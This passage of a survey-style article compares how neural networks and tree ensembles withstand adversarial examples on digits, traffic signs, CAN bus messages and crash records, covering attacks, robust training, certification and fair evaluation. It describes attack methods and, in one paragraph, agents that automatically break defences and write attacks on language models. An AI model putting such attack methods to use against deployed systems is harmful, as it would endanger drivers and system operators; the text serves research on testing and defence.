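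The researchers computed FGSM and PGD attacks on a neural network and tested both the network and the trees on the altered messages. The attack budget, which is the most that any byte could change, was 1 or 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the share of malicious messages that each model missed, first without an attack and then under PGD with a budget of 5. The first figure in each cell is calculated from the study's counts. Some attacked sets are smaller because the researchers discarded altered messages that broke the protocol's rules.

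| Malicious messages | Forest | Extra trees | XGBoost | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random data | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 51% | 2% → 4% |
| False maximum speed | 3% → 53% | 3% → 19% | 3% → 50% | 25% → 21% |
| Reverse light off | 44% → 99.7% | 43% → 99.7% | 43% → 99.2% | 63% → 86% |
| Reverse light on | 2% → 93% | 2% → 50% | 2% → 93% | 11% → 46% |

Hossain and Moriano conclude that extra trees were the most robust and that attacks fully compromised the network in some cases. The second conclusion is based on a fifth type of message, a false engine temperature, where the network missed all six messages in the attacked set. But it had also missed all 88 messages of this type before any attack. On each of the four types in the table, the network missed fewer attacked messages than either the forest or XGBoost, and it did about as well as extra trees overall.

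The data do not support a firm ranking in either direction. Under FGSM, most models missed exactly the same share of messages with a budget of 5 as with a budget of 1, often close to the share they missed without an attack. FGSM may therefore have left many messages unchanged, perhaps because the network's gradient was zero. PGD starts from a random point, so random changes rather than a deliberate attack could have caused some of the damage in the table. The study's overall scores also conflict with its counts. For the "reverse light on" messages, the forest's errors under FGSM imply a correlation of about 0.93 between its answers and the true labels, but the study reports 0.206.

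### From digits and network traffic to road signs

A literature search found no experiment that attacked both a tree ensemble and a neural network on GTSRB or any other traffic-sign images. The search did not cover lidar features, so a comparison on those may exist. Research on attacks in driving perception has concentrated on neural networks. Yan and Yin's review treats the problem as one of deep networks, and all eight sign classifiers that Pavlitska and colleagues compared were networks. In the pedestrian detector, researchers replaced the final forest with a network and kept the features the same. That setup would suit such a test, but they measured only accuracy without attacks.

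Some conclusions should carry over because they follow from how trees work. A threshold close to many training examples is easy to cross, whether the feature is a pixel or an edge measurement. ZOO can fail on piecewise-constant models in any field. Averaging trees that use different features makes attacks require larger changes under L0 and L2 but not necessarily under L-infinity, so a forest might be more robust to a small sticker than to faint changes across a whole sign.

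The measured distances and rankings are much less likely to hold for road signs than for MNIST digits. Road signs have more varied backgrounds and lighting, and the forests that classified signs took HOG features as input instead of pixels. Results for digits and signs differ even among neural networks. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), attacks computed on a substitute network transferred more often to a GTSRB road-sign classifier than to a digit classifier, and with smaller changes.

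The share of features an attacker can change may matter most. The trees did best in Zaro's experiment, where the attacker could change only slightly more than half of the features. In the other direct comparisons, where the attacker could change all of them, at least one tree ensemble did badly. This pattern fits Zaro's explanation, but the five experiments differ in too many other ways to establish the cause. An attacker who controls the whole image can influence every feature used by a forest that classifies signs from HOG features, though not each one independently. A crash-risk model that takes the weather, the lighting and the type of road as inputs may be better protected if the attacker can't falsify those records.

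## Training and verifying each kind of model against attack

Most of the models compared so far were trained without an attacker in mind. Researchers can also train either kind of model to resist attack, and for some inputs they can prove that no perturbation within the budget will change the model's prediction. Both tasks depend on calculating the worst change an attacker could make, which is much easier for trees than for networks.

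### Training networks on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the total loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image within the budget:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ]

Here f is the network, L is the loss, and yᵢ is the correct label of image xᵢ. For each batch of images, the software runs several steps of PGD on every image against the network's latest weights, then adjusts those weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

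Training with ten PGD steps per image needs about eleven times as many gradient calculations as usual. The network also typically loses some accuracy on unaltered images. More fundamentally, PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a network that withstands it may still fail under a stronger attack.

Adversarial training has improved considerably. On CIFAR-10, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under PGD with a budget of about 8/255, while the network in Cohen and Giryes's experiments reached 71.84%. Retraining was less successful on OpenPilot, where it helped at close range but caused large errors on distant vehicles.

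### Proving that a network's answer cannot change

One way to certify a network is to bound its output. If each pixel can change by at most ε, software can calculate the lowest and highest value of every unit in the first layer, use those ranges to bound the second layer, and continue up to the class scores. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, no attack that changes each pixel by at most ε can succeed.

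These bounds can be too cautious, as a network with two inputs shows. Suppose x₁ = 0.60 and x₂ = 0.30, and the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

lead of the correct class = h₂ − h₁ − 0.30

With a budget of 0.05, h₁ is at most 0.40 and h₂ is at least 0.80, so the lead is at least 0.10 and the answer is certified. With a budget of 0.10, h₁ could reach 0.50 and h₂ could fall to 0.70, so the lower bound on the lead drops to −0.10 and the answer is not certified. No attack succeeds at that budget, however, because h₁ reaches 0.50 only when x₁ is high and h₂ falls to 0.70 only when x₁ is low, so both can't happen at once. The true lead near this input is 2x₂ − 0.30, which stays at or above 0.10.

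The slack tends to grow from layer to layer. Researchers can reduce it by training the network to minimise the loss calculated from the bounds, though this usually lowers accuracy. Exact methods have no slack, but their running time grows exponentially with the number of hidden units, as Andriushchenko and Hein note. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos write in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) that exact verification is generally possible for tree ensembles but not for state-of-the-art networks.

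Randomised smoothing doesn't look inside the network at all. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and outputs the label that the network gives most often. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that label, and p is above one half, the label can't change under any alteration with an L2 size below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

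where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

This guarantee is much weaker under L-infinity. Changing all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by ε produces an L2 change of about 55ε, so an R of 0.58 covers an ε of only 0.0105, or less than three brightness steps out of 255. For larger images, the same R covers an even smaller ε. Andriushchenko and Hein left smoothing out of their comparison because it was competitive only for small L-infinity budgets. The software also has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Classifying thousands of noisy copies would be hard to do within the 90 milliseconds that Kapse cites for city driving.

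### Choosing splits for the worst case

A tree has no gradient for adversarial training to use, but its builder can take the attacker into account when choosing each split. In their 2019 study of robust trees, Chen and colleagues start from the fact that a split tests only one feature. For a split on feature j with threshold η, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can move a training example to the other side only if its value lies between η − ε and η + ε. Chen and colleagues call these examples the ambiguity set. They replace the usual score of a split, S, with its worst case:

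RS(j, η) = the lowest S that the attacker can cause by moving examples in the ambiguity set

The algorithm then picks the split with the highest RS.

In an example with ten points and two features, ordinary training of a decision tree picks a split with an accuracy of 0.8, but an attacker can move any of the ten points across the threshold and so cut the accuracy to 0. Robust training picks a split on the other feature, which has an accuracy of only 0.7 but keeps it under any attack within the budget.

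Calculating RS exactly takes too long. Each example in the ambiguity set can fall on either side of the split, so 20 examples give more than a million arrangements, and the algorithm would have to check them all for every candidate split at every node. Chen and colleagues therefore check only four arrangements for boosted trees: no example moves, all the ambiguous examples go left, all go right, or they all switch sides. They use the lowest of the four scores to approximate RS.

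The table shows the effect on boosted trees. Distances are average L-infinity changes on features rescaled to between 0 and 1. The label-only attack is the search by Cheng and colleagues described earlier.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary → robust | Distance, ordinary → robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.064 → 0.315 | Exact |
| MNIST, ten digits | 98.0% → 98.0% | 0.072 → 0.373 | Label-only |
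| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.3% → 90.3% | 0.049 → 0.156 | Label-only |
| Forest cover type | 87.7% → 84.7% | 0.061 → 0.081 | Label-only |
| HIGGS | 76.0% → 70.9% | 0.014 → 0.022 | Label-only |
| RNA sequences | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.054 | Exact |

The distances from the label-only attack are probably too large. On the 2-or-6 task, the attack found an average distance of 0.168 for the ordinary trees, more than twice the true minimum.

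On the digits, robust training increased the distance about fivefold with almost no loss of accuracy, while on the RNA data it lowered accuracy by 8.5 points and increased the distance much less. The digits are unusually favourable because more than 80% of MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white, so a threshold halfway between the two still separates them after a change of 0.3. Andriushchenko and Hein found that almost all thresholds in their robust trees for this task were between 0.3 and 0.7, while those in ordinary trees were often very close to 0 or 1. Photographs of road signs contain far more intermediate shades.

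Chen and colleagues also suggest why adding attacked examples to the training data had worked poorly for boosted trees. A network adjusts all its weights in response to each new attack. Boosting never revises the trees it has already built, so only later trees learn from the new examples and the brittle early ones stay in the model.

### What robust training costs

Later methods reduced the computation needed to find robust splits. GROOT, which Vos and Verwer introduced in 2021, finds the best split against a worst-case attacker with a constant amount of extra computation per candidate split. In July 2025, Gerlach and colleagues compared it with seven other methods for training tree ensembles. They used six datasets, none from driving, and verified each model with an exact solver. The table shows results for six of the methods on two of the datasets. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack,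 accuracy under the worst attack within the budget, and training time.

| Method | Payment fraud | Radar signals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77% → 10% (0.3 s) | 92% → 83% (0.2 s) |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% → 3% (2.2 s) | 85% → 80% (0.2 s) |
| GROOT forest | 77% → 76% (2.5 s) | 94% → 92% (0.5 s) |
| Forest with Chen and colleagues' splits | 76% → 73% (2.2 s) | 94% → 88% (0.3 s) |
| Boosted trees with Chen and colleagues' splits | 74% → 41% (3.1 s) | 91% → 80% (0.3 s) |
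| Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting | 78% → 78% (2,823 s) | 92% → 90% (36 s) |

GROOT came within two points of the most robust method on the fraud data and trained in about a thousandth of the time. Forests built with GROOT or with Chen and colleagues' splits took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, and verification time grew steeply with the depth and number of trees. Boosted trees were generally quicker to verify than forests.

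The fraud results need some caution. Gerlach and colleagues chose a budget of only 0.00015 so that attacks would succeed on about 10% of the inputs that an ordinary forest classified correctly, but attacks succeeded on a far larger share for the ordinary forest in the table. The two forests came from separate tuning runs, so robustness may depend heavily on settings such as tree depth. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can look robust by predicting the most common class most of the time.

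### Why one tree is easy to verify and many are hard

For a single tree, the leaf-by-leaf search for the smallest attack can also prove that a prediction is robust. The prediction is certified if every leaf the attacker can reach has the correct label.

Running the same check on each tree separately is not enough to verify an ensemble. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that vote. All three correctly classify an input whose first feature is 11, and the attacker can change that feature by up to 2. The first tree goes wrong if the value drops to 10, and the second goes wrong if it rises above 12. The third tree's threshold is 17, which the attacker can't reach. No single change fools both vulnerable trees, so the majority is always right. In a large ensemble, the software has to work out which of a huge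 number of attacks on individual trees can be combined, and this makes the general problem NP-complete.

A quick alternative is to assume that they are all compatible. Andriushchenko and Hein take the worst leaf the attacker can reach in each tree and add up the values:

lowest score of the ensemble ≥ worst leaf of tree 1 + worst leaf of tree 2 + …

If the sum still favours the correct class, the answer is certified. In the three-tree example the sum is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the test fails to certify the ensemble even though it is robust. The bound is loose because, as in the two-input network, it assumes that one input can be high and low at once.

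Andriushchenko and Hein build each new tree to lower the loss calculated from this sum. As a result, the finished ensemble's certified error rate is only slightly above its exact error rate under attack. On eight two-class tasks, the gap was at most half a percentage point, compared with as much as ten points for ordinary boosted trees.

Two of those tasks use German traffic signs, so their certified results are the closest to driving perception. One task is to distinguish a 100 km/h limit sign from a roadworks sign, and the other is to distinguish a 30 km/h limit sign from a 70 km/h one. Each cell gives the error on unaltered images and the exact error under the worst L-infinity change of up to 8/255.

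| Training | 100 or roadworks | 30 or 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9% → 6.0% | 14.2% → 31.4% |
| On attacked examples | 1.0% → 8.4% | 16.2% → 26.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' splits | 1.5% → 9.7% | 11.5% → 28.8% |
| Andriushchenko and Hein's bound | 2.6% → 4.7% | 13.8% → 20.9% |

Training on the bound gave the lowest error under attack on both pairs, but the gains were modest compared with those on the digits. On the easier pair, the other two robust methods had higher error under attack than ordinary training.

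### Certified trees beside certified networks

Andriushchenko and Hein also compared their trees with certified convolutional networks from other studies. In each pair of figures, the first is the error rate on unaltered images and the second is the certified error, the highest error rate that any attack within the L-infinity budget could cause.

| Images | Budget | Robust boosted trees | Best network | Certified errors of other networks |
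|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.68% → 12.46% | 1.66% → 8.05% | 19.32%, 26.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 14.15% → 23.17% | 14.50% → 30.70% | 34.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 58.46% → 74.69% | 50.51% → 67.96% | 70.79%, 78.22%, 79.73% |

The trees had the lowest certified error on Fashion-MNIST, the second lowest on MNIST and the third lowest on CIFAR-10. This is a strong result for models that test one pixel at a time, and Andriushchenko and Hein interpret it partly as a sign of how much accuracy networks lost so that their robustness could be proved.

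A model with a higher certified error can still be more robust. Attacks on the trees caused exactly as many errors as the certificate allowed, so their true error under the worst attack is known to be 12.46%. One MNIST network had a certified error of 19.32%, but the attacks tried on it produced an error of only 7.95%. Its true error under the worst attack lies between those two figures and could be well below that of the trees.

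The network results date from 2018 and 2019, so the table doesn't show how trees compare with networks trained today. Adversarial training has improved since then, although it still doesn't prove that a network is robust. The network that got 71.84% of CIFAR-10 photos right under PGD did far better than the robust trees, which got 41.5% right without any attack and 25.3% under the worst one. PGD may have missed some successful attacks on the network, but the trees would match it only if PGD had missed them on almost half of all the photos.

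### Ensembles built to be easy to verify

Research on trees since 2019 has also produced ensembles designed to be easier to verify. In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who can change any b features by any amount, which is an L0 budget. They randomly divide the features into 2b + 1 separate groups and train one tree on each. The attacker can affect at most b trees, so at least b + 1 are unaffected and form a majority. To improve accuracy, the algorithm repeats this with new random groups and combines all the trees. The unaffected trees are still a majority, because the attacker can affect at most b trees in every set of 2b + 1.

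The untouched trees must still classify the image correctly, although each uses only a small share of the features. For a 20-by-20-pixel sticker on a 100-by-100-pixel image, b is 400, so each of the 801 trees would use about 12 scattered pixels, too few for most of them to recognise a sign. The method also gives no protection against faint changes across the whole image, which alter every feature.

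Large-spread ensembles, which Calzavara and colleagues studied in 2023, relax this separation. Trees may share a feature if their thresholds for it are more than twice the budget apart, so that no change within the budget can cross thresholds for that feature in two different trees. This spacing prevents the conflict between the thresholds at 10 and 12. It also means that attacks on different trees always use different features, so the attacker can combine them.

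Verifying a vote among m trees then takes four steps:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that makes it wrong.
2. Sort the trees by the size of that change.
3. Take the cheapest trees that together make up a majority.
4. Combine their changes and compare the total with the budget.

Suppose an ensemble has five trees, an attacker can change the input by at most 0.10, and the three smallest changes that each flip one tree's vote are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.08. Their combined size is 0.08 under L-infinity (the largest of the three) and 0.094 under L2 (the square root of the summed squares), so an attack exists under either norm. Under L1 it is 0.15 (the sum), which exceeds the limit, so the prediction is certified. For an ensemble with m trees and N nodes in total, the check takes time proportional to N + m log m.

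Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees from a standard forest broke the condition, because trees tend to reuse the same thresholds on the most useful features. Their training algorithm therefore selects trees with few conflicts and pushes apart the thresholds that still conflict.

Tests used forests of 101 trees and an L-infinity budget of 0.015. In distinguishing 2s from 6s, the large-spread and ordinary forests were both 99% accurate. The large-spread forest was robust on 94% of test images, compared with between 62% and 72% for the ordinary forest. On a malware dataset, the large-spread forest was more robust (88% versus 78%) but less accurate (88% versus 98%). Verifying the large-spread forest on the whole digit test set took 129 seconds, while an existing verifier took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest and failed on 190 images. The difference in time reflects changes to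 both the model and the verifier.

The budgets were small, and larger ones make the condition much harder to meet. If features range from 0 to 1, up to about 30 trees can use the same pixel at a budget of 0.015, 16 at the 8/255 budget from the traffic-sign tests, and only two at the MNIST budget of 0.3.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends the idea to boosted trees, whose leaves hold scores instead of votes. Under L-infinity, attacks on different trees don't share a budget, so the attacker can push every tree to its worst reachable leaf at once. Andriushchenko and Hein's sum is then exact, and verification takes time proportional to the number of nodes. This shortcut fails under the other norms, where the attacks share one budget.

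### Detecting evasion on a car's internal network

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani try to detect attacks on a tree ensemble rather than make the ensemble harder to fool. Their system, Maverick, leaves a CAN bus intrusion detector unchanged and records which leaf each message reaches in every tree. Ordinary messages tend to produce combinations of leaves similar to those from the training data, while adversarial ones tend to produce unusual combinations.

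An earlier method, OC-Score, compared each new leaf combination with a stored set, which was too slow for a car. Maverick instead uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani trained the autoencoder on leaf combinations from correctly classified messages, so a combination that it reproduces badly is probably adversarial.

| | 2019 Ford | 2021 Genesis G80 |
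|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detector | Random forest, 254 trees | XGBoost, 254 trees |
| Attacks in the data | Spoofing, denial of service | Flooding, random messages, malfunction |
| Evasions detected | 100% | 99.9% |
| False alarms | 0% | 0.1% |
| Time per message, Maverick | 74 microseconds | 56 microseconds |
| Time per message, OC-Score | 6,299 microseconds | 31,539 microseconds |

At the highest transmission rates considered, a message arrives every 112 microseconds, so Maverick can keep up but OC-Score can't. But the timings come from a PC with an Intel Core i7 processor, and a car's control units may be slower. A fully loaded bus carries 8,929 messages a second, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about nine false alarms every second.

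The detection rates apply to attackers who don't know about Maverick. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani computed the adversarial messages on a substitute ensemble and didn't try to evade the autoencoder. An adaptive attacker would look for a message that fools the ensemble while reaching a familiar combination of leaves. The paper's proof can't rule out such an attack because it assumes that adversarial messages produce less familiar combinations than normal ones.

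### Verifying models of accident records

Wang and colleagues applied formal verification to their models, which used US accident records to predict whether an accident had caused injury or death. The verifier searched for compatible leaves in small groups of trees, which gives a tighter bound than treating every tree separately, though the bound is still not exact. The table gives the results for XGBoost with a budget of 0.3. The last column, calculated from the study's accuracy, precision and recall, shows the error of a model that always predicts "no injury".

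| State | Error without attack | Injury accidents found | Certified error | Error of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 28% | 17% | 49% | 31% |
| Maryland | 33% | 36% | 40% | 37% |
| New York | 24% | 23% | 77% | 30% |
| Washington | 22% | 31% | 44% | 28% |

The models missed most of the accidents that caused injuries. A model that always gave the same answer would have had a lower certified error in all four states, since no attack could change its answer. The certified errors are upper bounds, and Wang and colleagues got better estimates with more thorough searches, so the true errors under attack may be lower. Still, a certified error is of little use in judging a model's value without its accuracy on the cases that matter. The budget also has no clear meaning for coded fields such as weather.

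### Whether easier proofs make up for lower accuracy

The evidence suggests that certified trees are less accurate than neural networks on images. The best certified trees for telling a 30 km/h sign from a 70 km/h sign misclassified 13.8% of unaltered images. All eight networks that Pavlitska and colleagues trained on German signs were at least 96.1% accurate, even though they had to distinguish far more than two signs.

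A rough calculation shows how common attacks would have to be for the trees to come out ahead. Suppose a network is wrong about 1% of unaltered signs and every attacked sign. The trees are wrong about 13.8% of unaltered signs and 20.9% of attacked ones. If a share q of all signs is under attack, the error rates are

network: 0.01 + 0.99q

trees: 0.138 + 0.071q

The trees make fewer mistakes only if q is above about 14%, even assuming that the network always fails under attack. One attacked sign in a dangerous place may matter more than many harmless mistakes, so average error is not the only consideration. But a car that often misreads ordinary speed limits would be unsafe even without an attacker.

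Better input features would make the trees more accurate but weaken the proof. With HOG features, a certificate would guarantee little about changes to the pixels. If the features come from a network, the proof also has to cover the network's layers, which is the difficulty that trees were supposed to avoid.

The case for certified trees is stronger on the CAN bus, where accuracy is less of an obstacle. Both of Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's tree ensembles classified essentially all unaltered test messages correctly. VoTE, the software they used to generate attacks, is a verifier for tree ensembles, so a similar experiment could measure how many of an intrusion detector's classifications can be certified. The perturbation budget would have to reflect which bytes an attacker can change without spoiling the attack.

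## What a fair robustness comparison has to control and report

Comparisons of networks and trees often use different kinds of evidence for each model. One model may take pixels and the other hand-made features, or a researcher may calculate a tree ensemble's robust accuracy exactly but only estimate the network's by attacking it. Carlini and colleagues published guidelines in 2019 for testing neural network defences, and most of their advice also applies to comparing two kinds of model. They warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

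### What the models should have in common

Both models should learn the same task from the same training images and be tested on the same test images. The attack should also alter the same input in both cases. If one model shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 pixels and the other to 40 by 40, the attack should change the original picture, and the resizing should count as part of each model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) likewise advises including preprocessing steps in the attack whenever possible.

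Both the mistakes a model makes anyway and those the attack causes lower its robust accuracy, so accuracy on unaltered images should be reported separately. Two models might both have a robust accuracy of 49%, one starting from 98% and the other from 70%. Of the images each model had classified correctly, the attack fools the first model on half and the second on only 30%. A researcher comparing average distances can use only images that both models classify correctly, as Kantchelian and colleagues did, but should state how many images that leaves out.

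Equal tuning effort is harder to define. Pavlitska and colleagues trained all eight of their sign networks for 100 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.01. Identical settings can favour whichever design they happen to suit, and a random forest has no learning rate. It is fairer to try the same number of configurations for each model and pick the best by the same criterion on the same validation images. Networks hardened by adversarial training should be compared with forests hardened with robust splits, and ordinary networks with ordinary forests.

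The researcher should also fix the norm and the main perturbation budget before seeing any results, because the ranking can depend on both. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured how the ranking of published defences changes with the budget. Under L2, 17 defences for CIFAR-10 moved at least five places, and under L-infinity, all ten models for ImageNet, a large photo collection, moved at least two. Similarly, on the 100 km/h and roadworks signs, the trees that Andriushchenko and Hein trained on their bound overtook ordinary trees only under attack.

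A curve of robust accuracy against budget shows such crossings. If d(x) is the smallest change that makes the model wrong about image x, with d(x) = 0 if the model is already wrong, the curve is

ρ(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε

Scionis and colleagues also combine the whole curve into one index of how far a model falls short of the best model at each budget. This avoids choosing a single budget, but two models with similar indices can do well at very different budgets.

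### The strongest suitable attack for each model

Running the same attacks on both models looks fair but can heavily favour one of them. AutoAttack, a standard test suite that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced, is a good example. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user:

- Two versions of Auto-PGD start with steps twice the size of the budget. They halve the step when progress stalls and return to the best image found so far.
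- FAB also uses gradients, but looks for a small change that is just enough to alter the label.
- The Square Attack uses only the model's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

The two versions of Auto-PGD use different losses because the usual one, −log p, can fail when a network gives the correct class a probability p very close to 1. The gradient can then be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Dividing all the class scores by 100 would leave the predicted label unchanged and could make the gradient usable again. The second loss avoids the problem by comparing gaps between scores, so their overall scale doesn't affect it.

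Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need gradients, which a random forest doesn't provide. AutoAttack would therefore test the network with four methods but the forest with only the Square Attack, which can miss narrow regions of error between thresholds. A forest that takes pixels as input should instead be tested with the exact program where that is fast enough, and with the leaf-tuple search and several query attacks where it isn't.

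How much computation an attack should get depends on what the experiment measures. If it measures the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example, each attack should run until more steps no longer find a closer one, even if one model needs far more steps than the other. If it measures how well a model resists an attacker limited to 5,000 queries, both models should face that limit. Reporting results at several points, such as 500, 5,000 and 50,000 queries, shows whether the attack was still improving when it stopped.

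A large number of queries does not guarantee a strong attack. Scionis and colleagues count each forward or backward pass through a network as one query. With 4,000 queries, their mixture of attacks matched or outperformed AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences under L2, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. This unit doesn't fully apply to trees, which have no backward pass, so a comparison should also report running times.

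### Adaptive attacks, by people and by software

A standard attack suite may miss a weakness specific to one model. Tramèr and colleagues found stronger attacks on all 13 published defences they examined, although nearly all had already been tested against attacks designed for them. In many cases the earlier researchers had reused an adaptive attack from another defence without tailoring it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones they replaced.

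Several of their methods would be useful against a forest behind a feature extractor. One is to alter an image until its internal features resemble those of an image from another class. Another is to use a query attack on any part of the system that has no useful gradient. They also recommend checking that the quantity an attack maximises corresponds to a wrong answer, since an attack can maximise the wrong quantity perfectly and still fail.

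Language-model agents have automated part of the work of adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had concluded "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a description of each defence and its code, and asked them to produce images that defeat it. A combination of agents broke 87% of simplified, homework-style defences and 37% of defences taken from real research code. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote algorithms that attack language models and outperform more than 30 existing methods. *Claudini* argues that such automated attacks should be the minimum standard for testing a defence.

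An agent could help make a comparison of networks and trees fairer. The researcher would give it the same time, computing budget and library of known attacks for each model, and check every altered image on the real model. Equal effort might still produce attacks of unequal strength, because far more published work and code covers attacks on networks than on trees. Neither study tested agents on tree ensembles.

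### Checks that an attack is working

An attack can fail without any error message, leaving the model looking robust. Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks that expose such failures:

- A larger budget should never reduce the attack's success rate.
- An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as one with a single step.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it does, the attack stopped too early.
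- Random changes of the same size should do less damage than the attack, even after 10,000 tries per image.
- With a very large budget, accuracy should fall at least to the level of random guessing.

The last check has a clear answer for images. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any sign plain grey, and a budget of 1 lets them replace it with any other picture. True robust accuracy at a budget of 1 is therefore zero for every model that can output more than one label. FGSM would still leave a forest's accuracy unchanged at that budget, which shows that the attack isn't working.

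Some checks depend on the type of model. On a network, gradient-free attacks should rarely succeed where gradient attacks fail. If they often do, the network is probably masking its gradients. On a forest, no attack should find a smaller change than the exact program does. If one does, there is a mistake in the program or the distance calculation.

Altered images should also still fool the model after being saved as ordinary image files, which store 256 brightness levels. Saving rounds the pixel values, which could undo the ART library's attack on trees because the attack's default step past a threshold is only about a quarter of one brightness level. The researcher should round the pixels first and then check the model's label and the size of the change.

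When researchers run several attacks on the same images, they should combine the results image by image. For example, if one attack fools a model on images 1 to 4 out of ten and another fools it on images 4 to 7, robust accuracy is 60% under each attack. An attacker who can use both fools the model on seven images, so the combined estimate is 30%.

Finally, other people should be able to repeat the tests, which requires the trained models, the code, every attack setting and a list of the software versions. According to a preprint of the benchmark study, Carlini and colleagues collected 211 papers that proposed defences and had public code, but got the code to run for only 46. The rest failed mostly because of outdated libraries or missing instructions.

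### Upper bounds, lower bounds and secure rankings

Attacks and proofs limit the minimal adversarial distance from opposite sides. Let r(x) be the largest budget at which a certificate covers image x, and a(x) the size of the smallest successful change that any attack has found. The true distance d(x) then satisfies

r(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ a(x)

An exact solver computes d(x) itself. If it runs out of time, it can still return the best attack found so far and a distance below which it has ruled out any attack.

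Robust accuracy has bounds of the same kind. At a given budget, it is at least the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certificate, and at most the share that it classifies correctly after every attack tested. We can be certain that one model is more robust than another on the test images only if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound.

The following figures are invented to show how this works:

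| Model | Certified (lower bound) | Correct after all attacks (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 35% | 62% |
| Random forest | 48% | 51% |
| Boosted trees, solved exactly | 30% | 30% |

The network and the forest are both more robust than the boosted trees. Even the network's lower bound of 35% exceeds the boosted trees' 30%. The network and the forest can't be ranked against each other, because the network's true figure could be anywhere from 35% to 62%, a range that includes the forest's. Comparing only attack results would put the network 11 points ahead, while comparing only certificates would put the forest 13 points ahead.

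Exact solvers often work for tree ensembles but not for large networks, and attacks give only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. If a forest has an exact robust accuracy of 45% and attacks reduce a network to 40%, the forest is more robust on those images. But if attacks reduce the network only to 60%, the network isn't necessarily more robust, because a better attack might take it below 45%. Showing that the network is more robust requires a certificate for it.

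### How many images and training runs

The bounds apply only to the images tested. If those images are a random sample, an approximate 95% confidence interval for an accuracy p measured on n images is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Rajhans and Khawarey used samples of 300 and 120 images for their black-box attacks on trees. At a robust accuracy of 50%, the 95% confidence interval is ±5.7 percentage points with 300 images and ±8.9 points with 120. With 1,000 images, it shrinks to ±3.1 points.

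Repeated images of the same sign make the uncertainty larger than it would be with the same number of independent images. GTSRB has about 30 images per physical sign, so its 12,630 test images probably show only about 400 different signs. If an attack works on one photo of a scratched sign, it will often work on the other 29. Choosing one image from each of 400 signs gives a valid interval of ±4.9 points at 50%. Alternatively, the researcher can use all the images and estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole signs.

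Testing both models on the same images helps in a different way. Continuing the invented example, suppose the percentages come from 300 images of different signs. The network's certificate covers 105 of them (35%), and the boosted trees withstand every attack on 90 (30%). If the two figures came from separate samples, the difference would be 5 points, plus or minus 7.5, and could easily be due to chance.

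With the same images, the researcher can count how the models differ on each one:

| | Trees robust | Trees not robust |
|---|---|---|
| Network certified | 80 | 25 |
| Network not certified | 10 | 185 |

Only the 35 images that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which model is better. If neither model had an advantage, each would be equally likely to be the correct one on any of these images, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur only 1.7% of the time (exact McNemar test). The corresponding interval for the difference is 3.8 points either way, about half as wide as before.

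The totals don't show how many images the models disagreed on, which affects how likely the network's lead is to arise by chance. If the models disagreed on 155 images, split 85 to 70 in the network's favor, the network would still lead by 5 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 26% of the time by chance. A paper should therefore publish the result for each image, not just the two averages.

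Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights can differ in robustness, and so can two forests trained on different random samples. If five training runs of a network gave robust accuracies of 41%, 46%, 47%, 49% and 52%, their average would be 47%, with a 95% interval of about 5 points either way. Photographing more signs would narrow the estimate for each run but hardly change the differences between runs. A claim about networks and forests in general therefore needs several training runs of each, and the report should give the results of all of them, not just the best one.

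### A four-arm experiment on German traffic signs

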